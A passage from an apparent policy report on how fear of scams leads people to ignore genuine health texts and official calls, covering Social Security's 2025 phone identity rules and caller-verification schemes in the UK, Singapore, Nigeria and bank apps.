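Suspicion was the most common reason among people who had received the text on their own phone, but it accounted for less than a quarter of the non-responses. That share includes people who thought the text was merely spam. The true share may still be higher, because the 95 people who didn't answer the researchers' call could include the most suspicious.

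If the same share applied in Rochester, about 2,500 of the patients who didn't respond would have suspected a scam or spam. This is a rough guess. The Kenyans were young and had agreed to receive texts, which should have made them less suspicious than patients who got no warning. But the Rochester list included thousands of people who didn't need a portal account, so suspicion could explain a smaller share of the non-responses there.

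Distrustful people may ignore an offer for reasons other than distrust. In *Trust and Privacy Concerns Among Cancer Survivors*, Shepperd, McBride and colleagues (2025) surveyed 368 women in Georgia who had survived ovarian cancer. Researchers had posted them an invitation to a website offering free genetic counselling for their families, and none had visited it. On average, the women distrusted health websites. But about 45% did not remember the invitation or were unsure whether they had received it, and they were no more or less distrustful than the women who did remember. Shepperd and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the low uptake to distrust.

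### Patients who mentioned scams

Patients in several smaller studies brought up scams themselves. In Cardiff, surgeons texted people who had had a hip or knee replaced more than two years earlier to ask whether they were happy with it. Blocker, Bullock and colleagues (2017), in *Using Text Messaging in Long-Term Arthroplasty Follow-Up*, interviewed eight patients who had replied, three of whom had thought the text might be a scam. It probably helped that the message named the patient's surgeon and operation, which patients praised. One suggested showing the hospital's name instead of an unknown phone number.

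*Development and Local Contextualization of Mobile Health Messages for Enhancing Disease Management* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot project in rural China in which 54 stroke patients were due to get recorded voice messages about taking their medicine and exercising. At first the calls came from a different number every day, which led some patients to fear phone scams and refuse to listen. The researchers used a single number in the main trial, but they also changed the time of the calls, slowed the recordings down and simplified the content, so the trial can't show how much the single number helped.

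In North Carolina, researchers showed 36 patients in focus groups sample texts offering a free diabetes test. Lenoir, Sandberg and colleagues (2023), in *Patient Perspectives on a Targeted Text Messaging Campaign*, quote a woman who thought the health system's general name at the top looked like a scam. She said she might take the text more seriously if it named her own doctor's office. Other patients were satisfied with the general name, or with the number that already sent their appointment reminders. The study is weak evidence of how poorer patients would respond to a real text, because participants were giving opinions on sample texts on a screen and two-thirds of them had a university degree.

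Logos do not reassure everyone. In *Do patients and the public understand and feel engaged and valued* (2026), a British study of research invitations, one participant was "very wary about being scammed" and said a university logo did not prove anything. Some recipients of the relief cards had the same doubt about the Treasury's seal.

The nearest parallel to the relief cards is a US cancer centre's scheme, offered by text, to repay patients for the costs of taking part in a trial. According to *Feasibility and Acceptability of Automated Texts to Offer, Screen, and Enroll Patients* (2026), patients were sceptical because nobody had systematically told them, when they joined the trial, to expect the texts. Some assumed the text was meant for someone else, and one deleted it.

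As with the relief cards, AI cannot explain most of these worries, because the Cardiff, Chinese, Kenyan and North Carolina studies took place before ChatGPT came out. The Rochester texts went out in 2025, but without an earlier round for comparison, nobody can say whether AI scams lowered the reply rate.

AI could also put patients off even when there is no scammer. Patients in every North Carolina focus group disliked words such as "automated" and "analysis" in the texts, and one woman asked why a robot was reading her records. They were more comfortable when they thought their doctor had looked at their file. A clinic that tells patients an AI system picked them for a test may get fewer replies, even from people who are sure the text is genuine.

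### Trials of known and unknown senders

Fiscella and Sanders contrast their 9% reply rate with the 62% that a Texas hospital got from 78,883 patients. The Texas patients had agreed to receive texts, and staff had told them what to expect. They also had more reason to answer, because they had just left hospital. The large gap therefore reflects differences in need as well as trust.

A randomised trial could separate them by sending the same text from a number patients know and from one they don't. If half of the patients on the Rochester list had received the texts from the practice's own number, the trial could probably have detected a rise from 5.3% to about 6.5% in the share answering questions. A familiar number might also get more replies because people notice it sooner or think the message concerns them, so the researchers would still need to phone some of the people who didn't reply,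 as the Kenyan team did. They should also count portal accounts and phones obtained, because a reply is of little use in itself.

The closest existing trials involved other kinds of contact. In one cited by Fiscella and Sanders, 54.3% of emergency medical services agencies answered a survey from a familiar sender, compared with 36.9% for an unfamiliar one, but agencies are not much like patients. *Who's calling?* (Callegaro, McCutcheon and Ludwig, 2010) describes an older Gallup experiment that found initial evidence that a recognised name on the phone's display makes people less likely to suspect a telemarketer.

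The largest trials used the phone surveys of children's vaccinations that NORC runs for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *An Evaluation of the Impact of Using an Alternate Caller ID Display*, Ravanam, Skalland and colleagues randomly set about 3.1 million calls to show either NORC's name or the CDC's. In *Evaluation of the Impacts of Neustar Caller Name Optimization*, Foster, Ravanam and colleagues later tested a service that keeps a number off phone companies' spam lists. They also tested adding the CDC's name and logo, which only some newer phones on one network could show. In the table, each pair of figures gives the result without the change, then with it.

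| Trial | Change | Calls that reached someone | People reached who answered the first questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravanam and colleagues, landlines | CDC's name instead of NORC's | 21.2%, 21.6% | 37.3%, 42.0% |
| Ravanam and colleagues, mobiles | CDC's name instead of NORC's | 26.0%, 26.3% | 22.2%, 22.4% |
| Foster and colleagues, mobiles | Number kept off spam lists | 37.1%, 40.4% | 20.7%, 21.6% |
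| Foster and colleagues, mobiles on one network | CDC's name and logo added | 37.0%, 37.3% | 20.8%, 22.5% |

Foster and colleagues counted only working numbers in the third column, so its figures are not comparable between the two trials.

Displaying the CDC's name hardly affected whether people answered, but it made landline users more willing to stay on the line. Ravanam and colleagues think this may be because the name matched what the interviewer then said. The effect on mobiles was tiny, as expected, since most mobiles show only the number unless the owner pays for a name service.

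Keeping the number off spam lists did more to get calls answered, especially on one network, where the share of working numbers reached rose from 34.5% to 45.1%. Some calls made without this service probably never rang. The share of numbers that appeared to be out of service was slightly higher without it, and Foster and colleagues suspect that some networks report blocked calls that way. A patient can therefore miss a genuine call because her phone company blocked it, and the caller may conclude that her number is out of service.

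These were survey calls to strangers, who lost nothing by hanging up. People might respond more strongly to their own clinic's name or to an offer they need.

The wording of a link also affects whether people trust a message. *Optimizing Web Links Used in Digital Vaccination Invitations to Raise Trust* (Oakley, Sayer and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments in which about 3,150 UK adults read an imagined email from the National Health Service (NHS) inviting them to book a COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw a link that the NHS had really used, which contained a contractor's name, the word "thirdparty" and a string of random characters. Of these people, 63% were unsure about using the link or unlikely to use it. In the first experiment, only 36% of them realised that the NHS ran the website. A link made up of "vaccine-booking" and the NHS's own domain raised that to 92%, and increased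 trust in the email and willingness to book.

Hiding the address behind the words "book here" also increased trust, but by less. A shortened link made no difference. This fits with *Development of a Health Text Message System to Support Stroke Prevention* (2025), in which people helping to design health texts said they distrusted shortened links and wanted messages to come from one consistent number.

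Of the two successful links, the clear one is better for patients because it gives a careful reader something to check. "Book here" could lead anywhere, and Oakley and colleagues note that scammers often hide links this way. Their experiments included no fake emails, so they can't show whether either link helped people tell real invitations from scams. Familiar senders raise a similar problem, because patients may also trust criminals who can copy the name or number. Some countries keep registers of approved senders for this reason.

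### Patients who cannot check online

In Rochester, patients in the poorest areas were the least able to check a strange text by logging in to the portal. Among the patients texted, 69.5% of those in areas with a median household income below $30,000 had an active account, compared with 84.7% in areas where the median was between $50,000 and $60,000. About half of the patients texted lived in the poorest areas, but only 14% of the survey respondents did.

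We therefore learn least from the survey about the people the project most wanted to reach. Greater distrust may not be the main reason they stayed away. In Georgia, women from racial and ethnic minorities trusted health websites more than white women did, although fewer of them had visited the genetic counselling site. Shepperd and colleagues also heard from older women who weren't confident that they could use a website safely. These women may be sure that the offer is genuine and still refuse it because they fear making a mistake online.

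In the Chinese pilot, 12 of the 40 patients who received texts never read them, often because they could not read or did not know how to open a message. Everyone who received voice messages listened to at least some of them. Voice messages can reach people who can't use texts, but people who rely on them are exposed to cloned voices and have no link or written sender to examine.

Fiscella and Sanders suggest putting the texting number on flyers and having receptionists, nurses or doctors tell patients about it. They also suggest announcing the texts through the portal, but note that this would not help people who haven't joined it. A receptionist can explain the number to a patient without internet access, but this takes staff time and works only if the patient visits.

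Telling patients when to expect contact may help as well. One woman with breast cancer, quoted in *Gauging the Changing Landscape* (2023), avoids scam calls by answering the phone only during the hour when her doctor is due to call. This works only when the call is scheduled.

Unexpected offers of help can be valuable too. In *Feasibility of Using Text Messaging to Identify and Assist Patients With Hypertension*, Kormanis, Quinones and colleagues (2024) texted patients with high blood pressure an unannounced link to questions about needs such as food, housing and transport. Only 17 patients, or 8.5%, completed the questions, and five of them had at least one unmet need. If needs were equally common among the roughly 180 others, about 50 people who could have used help did not ask for it. That estimate is weak because it rests on so few people, and the paper mentions lack of trust as only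 one possible reason for not responding.

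## Social Security's 2025 limits on proving identity by phone

Staff at the US Social Security Administration have to check that someone calling about a pension is really the pensioner, whereas the patients in Rochester had to check that a text came from their clinic. In 2025 the agency decided that security questions were no longer enough and planned to make many callers prove their identity online or at an office.

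A genuine claimant who can neither verify her identity online nor visit an office loses time and sometimes money. She is the one making contact, so this differs from the harm vulnerable people suffer when they refuse genuine contact. But the two harms have the same cause, because people who can't tell real contact from fake often protect themselves by refusing both.

### From March 2025 to late 2026

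For years, Social Security beneficiaries could move their payments to a new bank account by phoning the agency and answering questions about themselves. On 12 March 2025, the agency announced in *Correcting the Record about Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) that it would end this. It said that about 40% of direct-deposit fraud, in which a criminal diverts someone's payments, involved a call to change bank details. Six days later, it announced in *Social Security Strengthens Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025) that it would extend the limits to new benefit claims. From 31 March, people who could not use an online account would be able to start a claim by phone but would have to finish it at an office.

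The agency soon relaxed its plan for claims. In *Social Security Updates Recently Announced Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025), it moved the start to 14 April and exempted people applying for disability benefits, Medicare or Supplemental Security Income (a benefit for people on low incomes), saying that staff have several other chances to verify those applicants. In April it dropped the plan for retirement, survivor and family claims too. The Social Security Administration (2025) announced that software would check phone claims for unusual activity, and that only people whose claims looked irregular would have to visit an office.

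The rule for bank details remained in place. In an emergency notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the agency conceded that its stricter checks limited access by phone. As an alternative, it let callers log in to their online account, generate a one-time code called the Security Authentication PIN, and read it to staff.

In July the agency planned to require the same code for four routine tasks: checking a claim, changing an address, and getting a tax statement or a benefit letter (Nextgov/FCW, *Social Security plans new restrictions for its phone line, citing fraud*, 2025). AARP and other groups objected, and the agency replied that the code was optional. CNN's reporters found nothing in the filing to support this (Erie News Now, *Social Security is making it harder for seniors to do routine tasks*). In the filing, the agency estimated that 3.4 million people would decline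 the code and go to an office.

At the end of July the agency withdrew the plan and said callers no longer needed a code, even to change their bank details. But its internal instructions still required one for those changes, Government Executive reported in *SSA said it removed strict ID requirements on its phone line* (2025). The agency's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (March 2026) confirms that the stricter check applies only to changes of bank details. For other calls, the code is optional and saves about three minutes.

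The check itself appears not to have changed since. FedScoop's *SSA to tighten up service to identity theft victims under new law* (2026) reports that a law signed in October 2026 gives people whose Social Security numbers have been compromised a single point of contact at the agency, but this law deals with the aftermath of identity theft.

### How much phone fraud there was

The agency had good reason to worry about changes to bank details. Jill Hornick, who has taken calls at a Chicago-area office for 33 years, told Axios that she usually learns of a fraud when someone phones to say a payment hasn't arrived. She reads out the account on file, and the person says it isn't theirs. Data leaks have made the answers to security questions easier to obtain. The agency's inspector general had recommended stronger controls on direct-deposit changes in 2012.

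Losses to direct-deposit fraud are small compared with what Social Security pays out. Leland Dudek, the agency's acting head in March 2025, put them at $100 million a year, which Axios' *DOGE Social Security plan targets small fraud at possible high cost* (2025) calculates as 0.00625% of benefits. If 40% of that money was lost through phone calls, phone fraud came to $40 million a year. An unnamed source told Axios that the share was about half. Government Executive puts phone fraud much lower, at under 0.0003% of benefits, which would be less than $5 million.

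The agency had said that 40% of bank-detail frauds involved a call, but the figure changed meaning as officials repeated it. An engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said on television that 40% of calls to change bank details came from fraudsters, and Elon Musk and Vice President Vance made similar claims. The agency's figure could be true even if nearly every caller was honest.

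Dudek later said that the agency had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts by phone and online in 30 days. At that rate, it would stop about 240,000 a year. Even if all of them were phone calls about bank details, they would equal only about 6% of the 3.9 million people the agency expected to need a code each year.

The Social Security Administration found little sign of fraud when it checked new claims made by phone. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025) describes an internal document from May 2025, which reports that software flagged under 1% of more than 110,000 phone claims and that only two were highly likely to be fraudulent. To run the check, the agency held each claim for three days, which slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. It then dropped the hold.

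The March plan would have required everyone without a usable online account to visit an office for these claims, but the check gives little reason to think that many claimants were impostors. Software that looks for odd patterns may miss a careful impostor, so the true number could be higher than two. The agency published no comparable evidence for the four routine tasks in the July plan. A criminal could use a change of address to intercept someone's post, but Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank that opposed the rules, knew of nothing to suggest that any of the four was a significant fraud risk.

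While it tightened the phone rules, the agency loosened an online safeguard. In March 2025 it cut the hold on online changes of bank details from 30 days to one business day. Hornick said staff had introduced the hold to limit internet fraud, and that most of the fraud she sees begins online. The agency planned to use a Treasury service that verifies bank accounts instantly, which may be a better safeguard than a delay.

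### Who would have to travel

The agency expected about half of the people who changed their bank details by phone to fail the new requirements. That meant nearly 2 million extra office visits a year, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Nearly 2 Million More People Will Need to Visit Social Security Offices*. With the July plan, there would have been 5.3 million extra visits, a 17% increase over the previous year's visits.

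Six million older Americans would have to travel more than 45 miles to reach their nearest Social Security office. More than 6 million don't drive, and nearly 8 million have a medical condition or disability that makes travel difficult. These groups overlap, and many people in them have internet access and would never need to go. The people most at risk have trouble travelling and also lack a computer, a smartphone or the confidence to use one.

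The offices were also short of staff. The think tank reports in *Trump Administration Plans to Force Millions More Seniors and People With Disabilities* that nearly 2,000 field office employees took buyouts in 2025, and that the agency moved about 1,000 more to its national phone line. People who had always gone to an office would therefore have waited longer too.

### Time, travel and stress

Researchers usually divide administrative burden into learning the rules, complying with them, and bearing the psychological strain. When the agency relied on security questions, its staff did most of the work of checking identity, and each new rule moved some of that work to the claimant.

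| Rule | Outcome | Extra time for the claimant | Extra travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity proof online or in person for new claims | Dropped before it began | Setting up an online account or booking an appointment | A visit for people without a usable account |
| Fraud check on phone claims | Three-day hold dropped in 2025 | Slower payment | A visit for flagged callers, under 1% |
| Code for changing bank details | In force | About 11 minutes with a code, 32 by another method, including waits | Up to 1.9 million visits a year, on the 2025 estimate |
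| Code for four routine tasks | Dropped in July 2025 | Logging in before or during the call | 3.4 million visits a year, on the agency's estimate |

In newer estimates from its March 2026 notice, the agency expects that about 529,000 (20%) of the 2.64 million people a year who ask to change their bank details will do it by phone with a code. It expects another 26,000 to try a code and fail, and the remaining 2.08 million or so to drop out and use another method, possibly the website, an office or their bank.

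Some of those people have lost very little. A caller who hears the recorded reminder that her bank can do it, and then calls the bank, may be better off. The agency does not estimate how many of them go to an office, so nobody can tell from its figures whether the 2025 estimate of nearly 2 million visits was right.

The agency values all this time, including waiting but not travel, at $28.5 million a year. In its 2025 notice, it valued an hour of claimants' time at the average US wage, $32.66. In its 2026 notice, it used $23.47, an average of wages and disability payments. At the earlier rate, the total would be nearly $40 million.

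The think tank's estimates imply a little over half an hour of driving per visit, assuming no traffic. If all 2.08 million people who drop out went to an office, their travel would add about $28 million at the agency's current rate, bringing the total to about $56 million. That is more than the $40 million to $50 million that phone fraud may cost each year. The real total is probably lower, because many people will have used the website or their bank instead. A diverted payment can take a month's income from one person, while most of the lost time is spread thinly over many people.

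Some journeys are much longer than the average. A Reddit user quoted in the study of blind people discussed below had gone to an office 12 times in five months, a 45-minute drive each time, and still had not completed a bank change and an identity check.

Stress is harder to measure in dollars. The rules changed so often that Jessica LaPointe, who leads the union for field office staff, said of the agency's managers, "They change their mind daily." Within about a week, more than 800,000 AARP members contacted Congress about the March plan. Bill Sweeney of AARP warned that scammers could exploit the confusion by posing as Social Security staff while people knew only vaguely that a deadline was coming.

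The agency can also take back some of this burden. In Alaska, it has sent mobile teams to remote communities to help people in person, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026).

### Blind and low-vision claimants

The rules assume that a person who cannot manage one route can use another. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026) describes blind people who found both the website and the office difficult. The study draws on 219 Reddit posts about Social Security and identity checks, and on Zoom interviews of about an hour each with blind and low-vision people. The abstract and participant list give 16 interviewees, 11 of them totally blind, but part of the method section gives 13. This makes the paper's counts of how many people had each problem unreliable, so the individual accounts are more useful.

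People need an online account to generate a code, and to open an account they must photograph an identity document and take a selfie. The photo has to line up with a frame that a blind person cannot see. One participant had tried several times to upload pictures of her ID and could no longer get her benefit letters or notifications. Another steadied the camera, photographed his card, and used text-recognition or AI software to check that he had the right side.

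One woman also had trouble logging in. The site emailed her a one-time password, but when she left the page to get it, she had to start again and the site sent a new one.

Visiting an office did not solve the problem. Participants described a check-in terminal with no braille or raised buttons, where a blind visitor had to bring a friend and say her Social Security number aloud within earshot of the waiting room. Oommen and Sharma argue that inaccessible identity checks make people less secure, because those who can't complete them alone give their details to helpers or use riskier methods.

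The barrier comes more from the design of the check than from face recognition itself. One participant could use Apple's Face ID, which guides the user with sound and vibration, but not the facial check offered for government accounts. Another had proved his identity to a company on a video call, with a person telling him where to hold the document. Social Security's internal policy allowed identity checks by video, but an employee told Nextgov/FCW that staff rarely did them.

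For several participants, the phone was the main accessible way to deal with Social Security. Oommen and Sharma say the 2025 rules eliminated phone verification, but some of it remained. When their study appeared, a blind person could still file a claim or change an address by phone by answering security questions. Only a change of bank details needed a code, and the agency made exceptions in cases of "dire need". Staff decide these exceptions case by case, using the same security questions that the agency considers too weak for other callers changing bank details.

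### Whether AI was a reason

The agency did not mention AI in its press releases of March and April 2025 or its notices of April 2025 and March 2026. In the 2026 notice, it blamed criminals who have become better at obtaining answers to security questions, which they can do with leaked data alone. Oommen and Sharma connect the rules to AI-generated faces, documents and voices. These are part of the background to the decision, but the agency did not give them as a reason.

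People who depend on the phone still worry about voice cloning. One participant had heard cloned voices and could not tell them from real ones, and another's neighbour lost $15,000 to a fake family emergency call. But a cloned voice adds little to a call to Social Security if staff don't know what the real beneficiary sounds like, since the impostor mainly needs the right answers. If the agency began to recognise people by their voices, that would suit many blind callers but would also give criminals a reason to clone callers' voices.

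Tighter visual checks, whether meant to stop AI fakes or ordinary thieves, would leave blind claimants more dependent on the phone. If AI then makes the phone less trustworthy, these claimants would have the fewest alternatives.

### A genuine call that resembles a scam

Under the 2026 procedure, a caller who asks to change her bank details first hears a recorded message saying she will need a code, and is put in a queue. A staff member then calls her back, reads out a web address or sends a link by text or email, and asks her to log in and read out an eight-digit number.

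Scammers also ring people, send them links and ask for codes. Someone who has requested a call from the agency has good reason to trust it, but may have to wait. In 2025 the average wait for a call back was two and a half hours. The phone service has since improved, and the agency reports that its national line answered in 5.6 minutes on average in fiscal year 2026. One of the blind participants had stopped answering unknown numbers after an attempted phone fraud and thefts from people she knew. If she didn't recognize the agency's number, she could miss a call she had asked for.

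A criminal could also copy the procedure by ringing a pensioner, saying that Social Security needed to confirm her account, and having her generate a code on the real website. The code stays valid for three hours, during which he could presumably use it to redirect her payments if he also had her personal details. Checking the web address would not protect her, because the address would be genuine. The published procedure includes no step in which staff prove their own identity to her.

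## Ways to check who is calling: the UK's 159 line, Singapore's gov.sg and a Nigerian code

A pensioner who has asked Social Security to ring her back has no easy way to confirm that the person on the line works there. Three checks that have been tried elsewhere could help in such a case. Customers of British banks can hang up and ring their bank through a number they already know. Singapore's government agencies send their texts under one protected name. Researchers in Nigeria gave people a code and quoted it in a later message. None of these checks requires people to judge whether a voice or a text is artificial, which they did badly in the listening tests.

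### Hanging up and dialling 159

Stop Scams UK, an industry body whose members include banks and phone companies, launched the 159 number in September 2021. As the title of Stop Scams UK's *Stop, Hang Up, Call 159* suggests, a customer who gets a worrying call about money hangs up and dials 159. An automated voice asks which bank she wants, and she answers by speaking or using the keypad. The call then goes to that bank's customer service department. Staff will tell her whether the first call was genuine, according to Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool*, a guide from the UK consumer group.

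Someone who hangs up to check a call still has to find the person who was trying to reach her if the call was genuine. Martin Lewis, founder of the consumer website MoneySavingExpert, advises people to ask which department the caller works in before hanging up. Someone who doesn't ask may confirm that her bank called but not find out why.

Stop Scams UK's *159 passes one million calls* put the 159 line's coverage at 99.2% of UK current accounts when it served 21 brands, and it now serves 27. Eight phone companies carry the line, but a few smaller ones have not connected. A call usually costs the national rate. White (2025) reported in *Martin Lewis* that a fault affected 159 calls from some Android phones on the Three network in April 2025.

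People had made a million calls to the UK's 159 line by spring 2025, at a rate of more than 1,600 a day. Stop Scams UK's *What your membership delivered in 2025-26* (2026) reports over 400,000 calls connected in the latest year and a 29% rise in daily volume. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 1,600 calls a day is about 580,000 a year. Perhaps the daily rate includes every call made and the 400,000 only those that reached a bank, in which case many callers never got through.

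Nobody has measured how much money 159 saves. Stop Scams UK suggests £4.5 million a year, assuming that 1% of calls prevented a loss of £1,000 each. The same document gives the average loss to bank impersonation as £8,800, which would raise the estimate to nearly £40 million. Nobody has counted the callers who found out that their bank's call was real either, which is the number that matters for refusal harm.

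When Which? tested banks' fraud lines a few years ago, callers waited about ten minutes on average in the morning, nine in the evening and usually longer in the afternoon. The BBC's *Fraud victims face call waiting lottery from banks* reports averages for individual banks of 16 seconds to more than half an hour. The slowest, the Co-operative Bank, blamed recruitment problems and sickness during the pandemic, so waits may be shorter now.

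The 159 line covers only banks, so a British pensioner who doubts a call from a benefits office or a clinic has to find the right number herself. Nationwide, a building society, also lets its members ring a freephone number or visit a branch to talk through a payment before they make it. Members need no smartphone or phone credit. Nationwide estimates that the service prevents £300,000 of losses a month, and it promises to reimburse members who lose money after its staff approve a payment, subject to its terms.

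### One sender name for Singapore's government

In Singapore, an organisation has to register a sender name before using it on text messages. *Launch of gov.sg*, a statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, says that from 1 July 2024 all agencies would replace their separate names with a single one, "gov.sg". The texts cover matters such as tax forms, public housing applications and medical appointments, as Hirdaramani describes in *Inside Singapore's plan to tackle SMS fraud with a single sender ID*. People can lose out by ignoring messages like these.

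Singapore's gov.sg help page tells people who receive a text to look for the sender name in lowercase letters, the agency's full name at the start and a standard footer at the end. All genuine messages also appear in one conversation. If any of these signs is missing, the recipient should report the text. A blind person's screen reader may not convey whether the sender name is in lowercase, but it can read out the rest.

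By MDDI's latest count, agencies have sent 391 million texts under the gov.sg sender name, 84% of the public recognise it, and criminals have sent no scam texts under it. That is a strong result for a check that takes the recipient a few seconds. But about one person in six does not recognise the name, and the ministry gives no figures on whether people now respond to more genuine texts.

The figure of zero also covers only ordinary text messages. The registry did not protect Apple's iMessage or Google Messages, so in late 2025 the Ministry of Home Affairs ordered both companies to stop senders faking the government's name (Truță, 2025, *Singapore Tells Apple and Google to Block Fake Messages*). Criminals still use iMessage to pose as courier companies, sending from overseas numbers or from email addresses made of random characters.

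Criminals who impersonate Singapore's officials mainly use phone calls and WhatsApp rather than texts, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). In 94.2% of cases, the first caller claimed to be from a bank, another financial firm or a phone company, then transferred the victim to a fake official. People aged 65 and over made up 40.8% of the victims.

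Reports of these scams fell by 23%, from 1,772 in the first half of 2025 to 1,363 in the first half of 2026, and losses fell by 31.7% to S$90.8 million. The sender name was in use throughout both periods, so its effect can't be determined from this comparison. Police and phone companies were also disconnecting tens of thousands of lines linked to scams, and scams that began with a phone call fell by 49.1%.

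### Marking government phone calls

Singapore is now trying to do for calls what it did for texts. In July 2026 a minister told parliament that government calls would start with a common prefix, beginning with the police (AsiaOne's *Calls from government agencies to start with common prefix* (2026)). Since 2 November the police have called the public from a single number, 6000 0999, and a gov.sg text follows each call (CNA's *Police to use single caller ID 6000 0999 from Nov 2* (2026)). If the text also follows unanswered calls, someone who ignored the phone will learn that the police really were trying to reach her.

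MDDI says the common prefix should help people recognise genuine government calls "and answer these calls". Few anti-scam measures in the cases so far have aimed to get people to answer genuine calls. The ministry also plans to display a government caller name.

The changeover may itself lead people to refuse genuine calls. *Police calls will soon come from a new 6000-0999 number* (Chee, 2026) notes that the police are the first agency to have a dedicated number. Until the others follow, a genuine call from a housing officer may come from an ordinary number, without the sign that people are learning to expect. The Singapore Police Force's *Know Who's Calling* (2026) presents the number as a way to recognise official police calls, but a hurried reader could think the whole government uses it.

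Phone companies also let customers block all calls from abroad, and more than 1.3 million subscribers have switched this on. The government recommends it to people who don't expect overseas calls. It takes them no effort and stops many scammers, but it also blocks calls from a son who rings from a foreign phone in an emergency.

### Asking a stranger on 1799

Someone in Singapore who is still unsure can ring the ScamShield Helpline on 1799 at any hour. The National Crime Prevention Council's *1st Anniversary of the 1799 ScamShield Helpline* reports that the helpline handled more than 128,000 calls and online chats in its first year, and that about 80% of callers wanted to know whether something was genuine. Its use per head of population was more than three times that of 159, though 1799 takes questions about any kind of scam.

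Mothership (2025), a Singapore news site, describes a helpline call from a man who had withdrawn S$40,000 on the instructions of a supposed central bank officer. He kept saying that an "undercover officer" was waiting downstairs to collect the money. The agent went through the signs of a scam and told him to make a police report, and he lost nothing. The agent could judge his whole story, while a bank's switchboard could only have told him about calls from the bank.

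The man rang because he already had doubts. A helpline does little for people who trust the scammer completely, as many of the investment and romance victims in the forum posts did.

The government also offers the ScamShield app, which blocks or flags suspicious calls and messages and lets users report them. It has 1.61 million installations, and in the third quarter of 2026 it blocked, filtered or flagged 4.4 million calls and messages. The ministry does not say how many of those were genuine. If the app silently filtered a clinic's number, it would do the same harm as the American spam lists.

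### A five-digit code in northern Nigeria

The Nigerian case is the only one in which researchers randomly varied the check and counted responses to a genuine message. For *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (2024), Byrne, Putman and colleagues worked with Amana Market, a digital platform for agricultural trade. In July and August 2022 they brought 780 people, mostly small business owners, to a laboratory in the city of Zaria.

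Before testing the code, the researchers compared three anti-fraud lessons with no lesson, with 195 people in each group. One lesson was a general warning. Another listed seven signs of fraud, which people wrote down from memory and then corrected. The longest added examples of each sign and took 25 minutes. Everyone then judged 20 invented messages and other approaches, half of which represented genuine contact.

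No lesson improved overall accuracy. By the paper's adjusted estimates, people without a lesson recognised about 72% of the frauds and 59% of the genuine messages. After the longest lesson, they recognised about 75% of the frauds and 54% of the genuine messages, and only the fall for genuine messages was statistically significant, at the loosest conventional level. People became more cautious, but their ability to tell frauds from genuine messages (d′) stayed at about 0.8. Kubilay and colleagues' tips had the same effect in Kenya. The lesson study could not have reliably detected an effect on genuine messages smaller than about 11%, so a modest benefit or harm from the shorter lessons remains possible.

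Both lessons that listed the signs made people 3% to 5% more confident in their judgements. After the lesson without examples, people also trusted digital financial services more and said they were more likely to use banks in future. Byrne and colleagues suggest that people felt safer because they felt better able to spot fraud. This could help someone who had been avoiding banks out of fear, but she would feel safer without having become better at spotting fraud.

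Four weeks later, 519 people took a short quiz on the signs of fraud, and all three lesson groups scored about 15% to 17% higher than the control group. The group that saw only the general warning, which listed no signs, did as well as the others. The higher scores may therefore reflect extra attention to fraud more than anything the lessons taught.

### What the code did

At the end of the session everyone received a five-digit code, and staff explained that it would prove later messages were genuine. Half chose their own code and the others received a random one. The team also texted people their codes as a record. Three weeks later everyone got a text asking for their month and year of birth, and a random half of these texts included the recipient's code. To check the code in the new text, a participant had to remember their own or find it in the old text, then compare them.

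Of the people whose text had no code, 24.6% replied with the information. The rate was 3.4 percentage points higher among those whose text had a code, a difference that could easily be chance. The results look different when split by who chose the code.

| Share who replied | Text without the code | Text with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned the code | 19.8% | 25.5% |
| Participant chose the code | 30.1% | 30.9% |

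People who had chosen their own code replied more often even when the text did not contain it. Choosing a code may have made the project more memorable, so that they recognised the request without the code.

The code also failed to protect against fakes. It works only if people refuse messages that lack it, but nearly a quarter of those who got no code sent their birth details anyway. They may have guessed correctly that the text came from the people they had met at the laboratory. A criminal who knew about the project could probably have got many of the same answers by sending the same text.

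Byrne and colleagues leave open whether codes can work. When they phoned participants afterwards, the most common reason people gave for not replying, with or without the code, was that they were too busy or forgot. A code can only persuade people who doubt the message. If 22% of the people who didn't reply had suspected a scam or spam, as in the earlier Kenyan trial of health texts, that would be about 17% of everyone in the study. The experiment could reliably detect a rise of about nine points or more, so the code would have had to persuade more than half of the doubters for the researchers to be fairly sure of detecting its effect. People would also have more reason to look for a code if the message offered them money or an appointment.

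The Nigerian code has a further weakness. It stays the same, so anyone who sees one message can copy it.

### Bank apps

Several banks now show in their apps whether they are on the phone to the customer. Monzo's *Making it clear when we're on a call with you* (2023) tells customers to open the app during the call and look at a banner, and to hang up if it shows that the bank isn't talking to them. Nationwide members open the "call checker" screen, which names the employee on the line or shows that there is no call. Barclays customers ask the caller to send a notification to their app. Singapore's main retail banks send a notification whenever they start a call, so the customer doesn't have to ask.

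Monzo told Which? that its customers had used the feature to report more than 18,000 fraud attempts since 2023, but did not say how many customers had used it to confirm a genuine call. CommBank, Australia's largest bank, has a similar tool called CallerCheck, and CommBank (2024) reported 3.8 million uses in one financial year. But CommBank's *What is CallerCheck?* explains that the bank also uses the tool to identify customers who ring in, so many of those uses were probably not prompted by suspicion.

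CallerCheck works for landline calls, which suits older customers who rarely use their mobiles, but they still need an up-to-date app to receive the notification. If they don't have one, the bank goes back to its standard security questions, which verify the customer's identity but not the caller's.

Criminals adapt to these checks. Australian police and CommBank warned in spring 2026 that scammers were copying the bank's hold music and co-ordinating calls to get around security checks, as Kane (2026) reports in *Warning issued as bank scams grow in sophistication*. A criminal could, for example, ring the bank in the customer's name while an accomplice keeps her on another line. The bank would send a real prompt to her app, and the accomplice would tell her that it proved he was calling from the bank. It would help if the bank stated clearly in the prompt that someone had rung it, and if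 customers in doubt hung up and used the number on their card, as CommBank advises in *Warning as impersonation scams become more sophisticated* (2026).

### Family passwords

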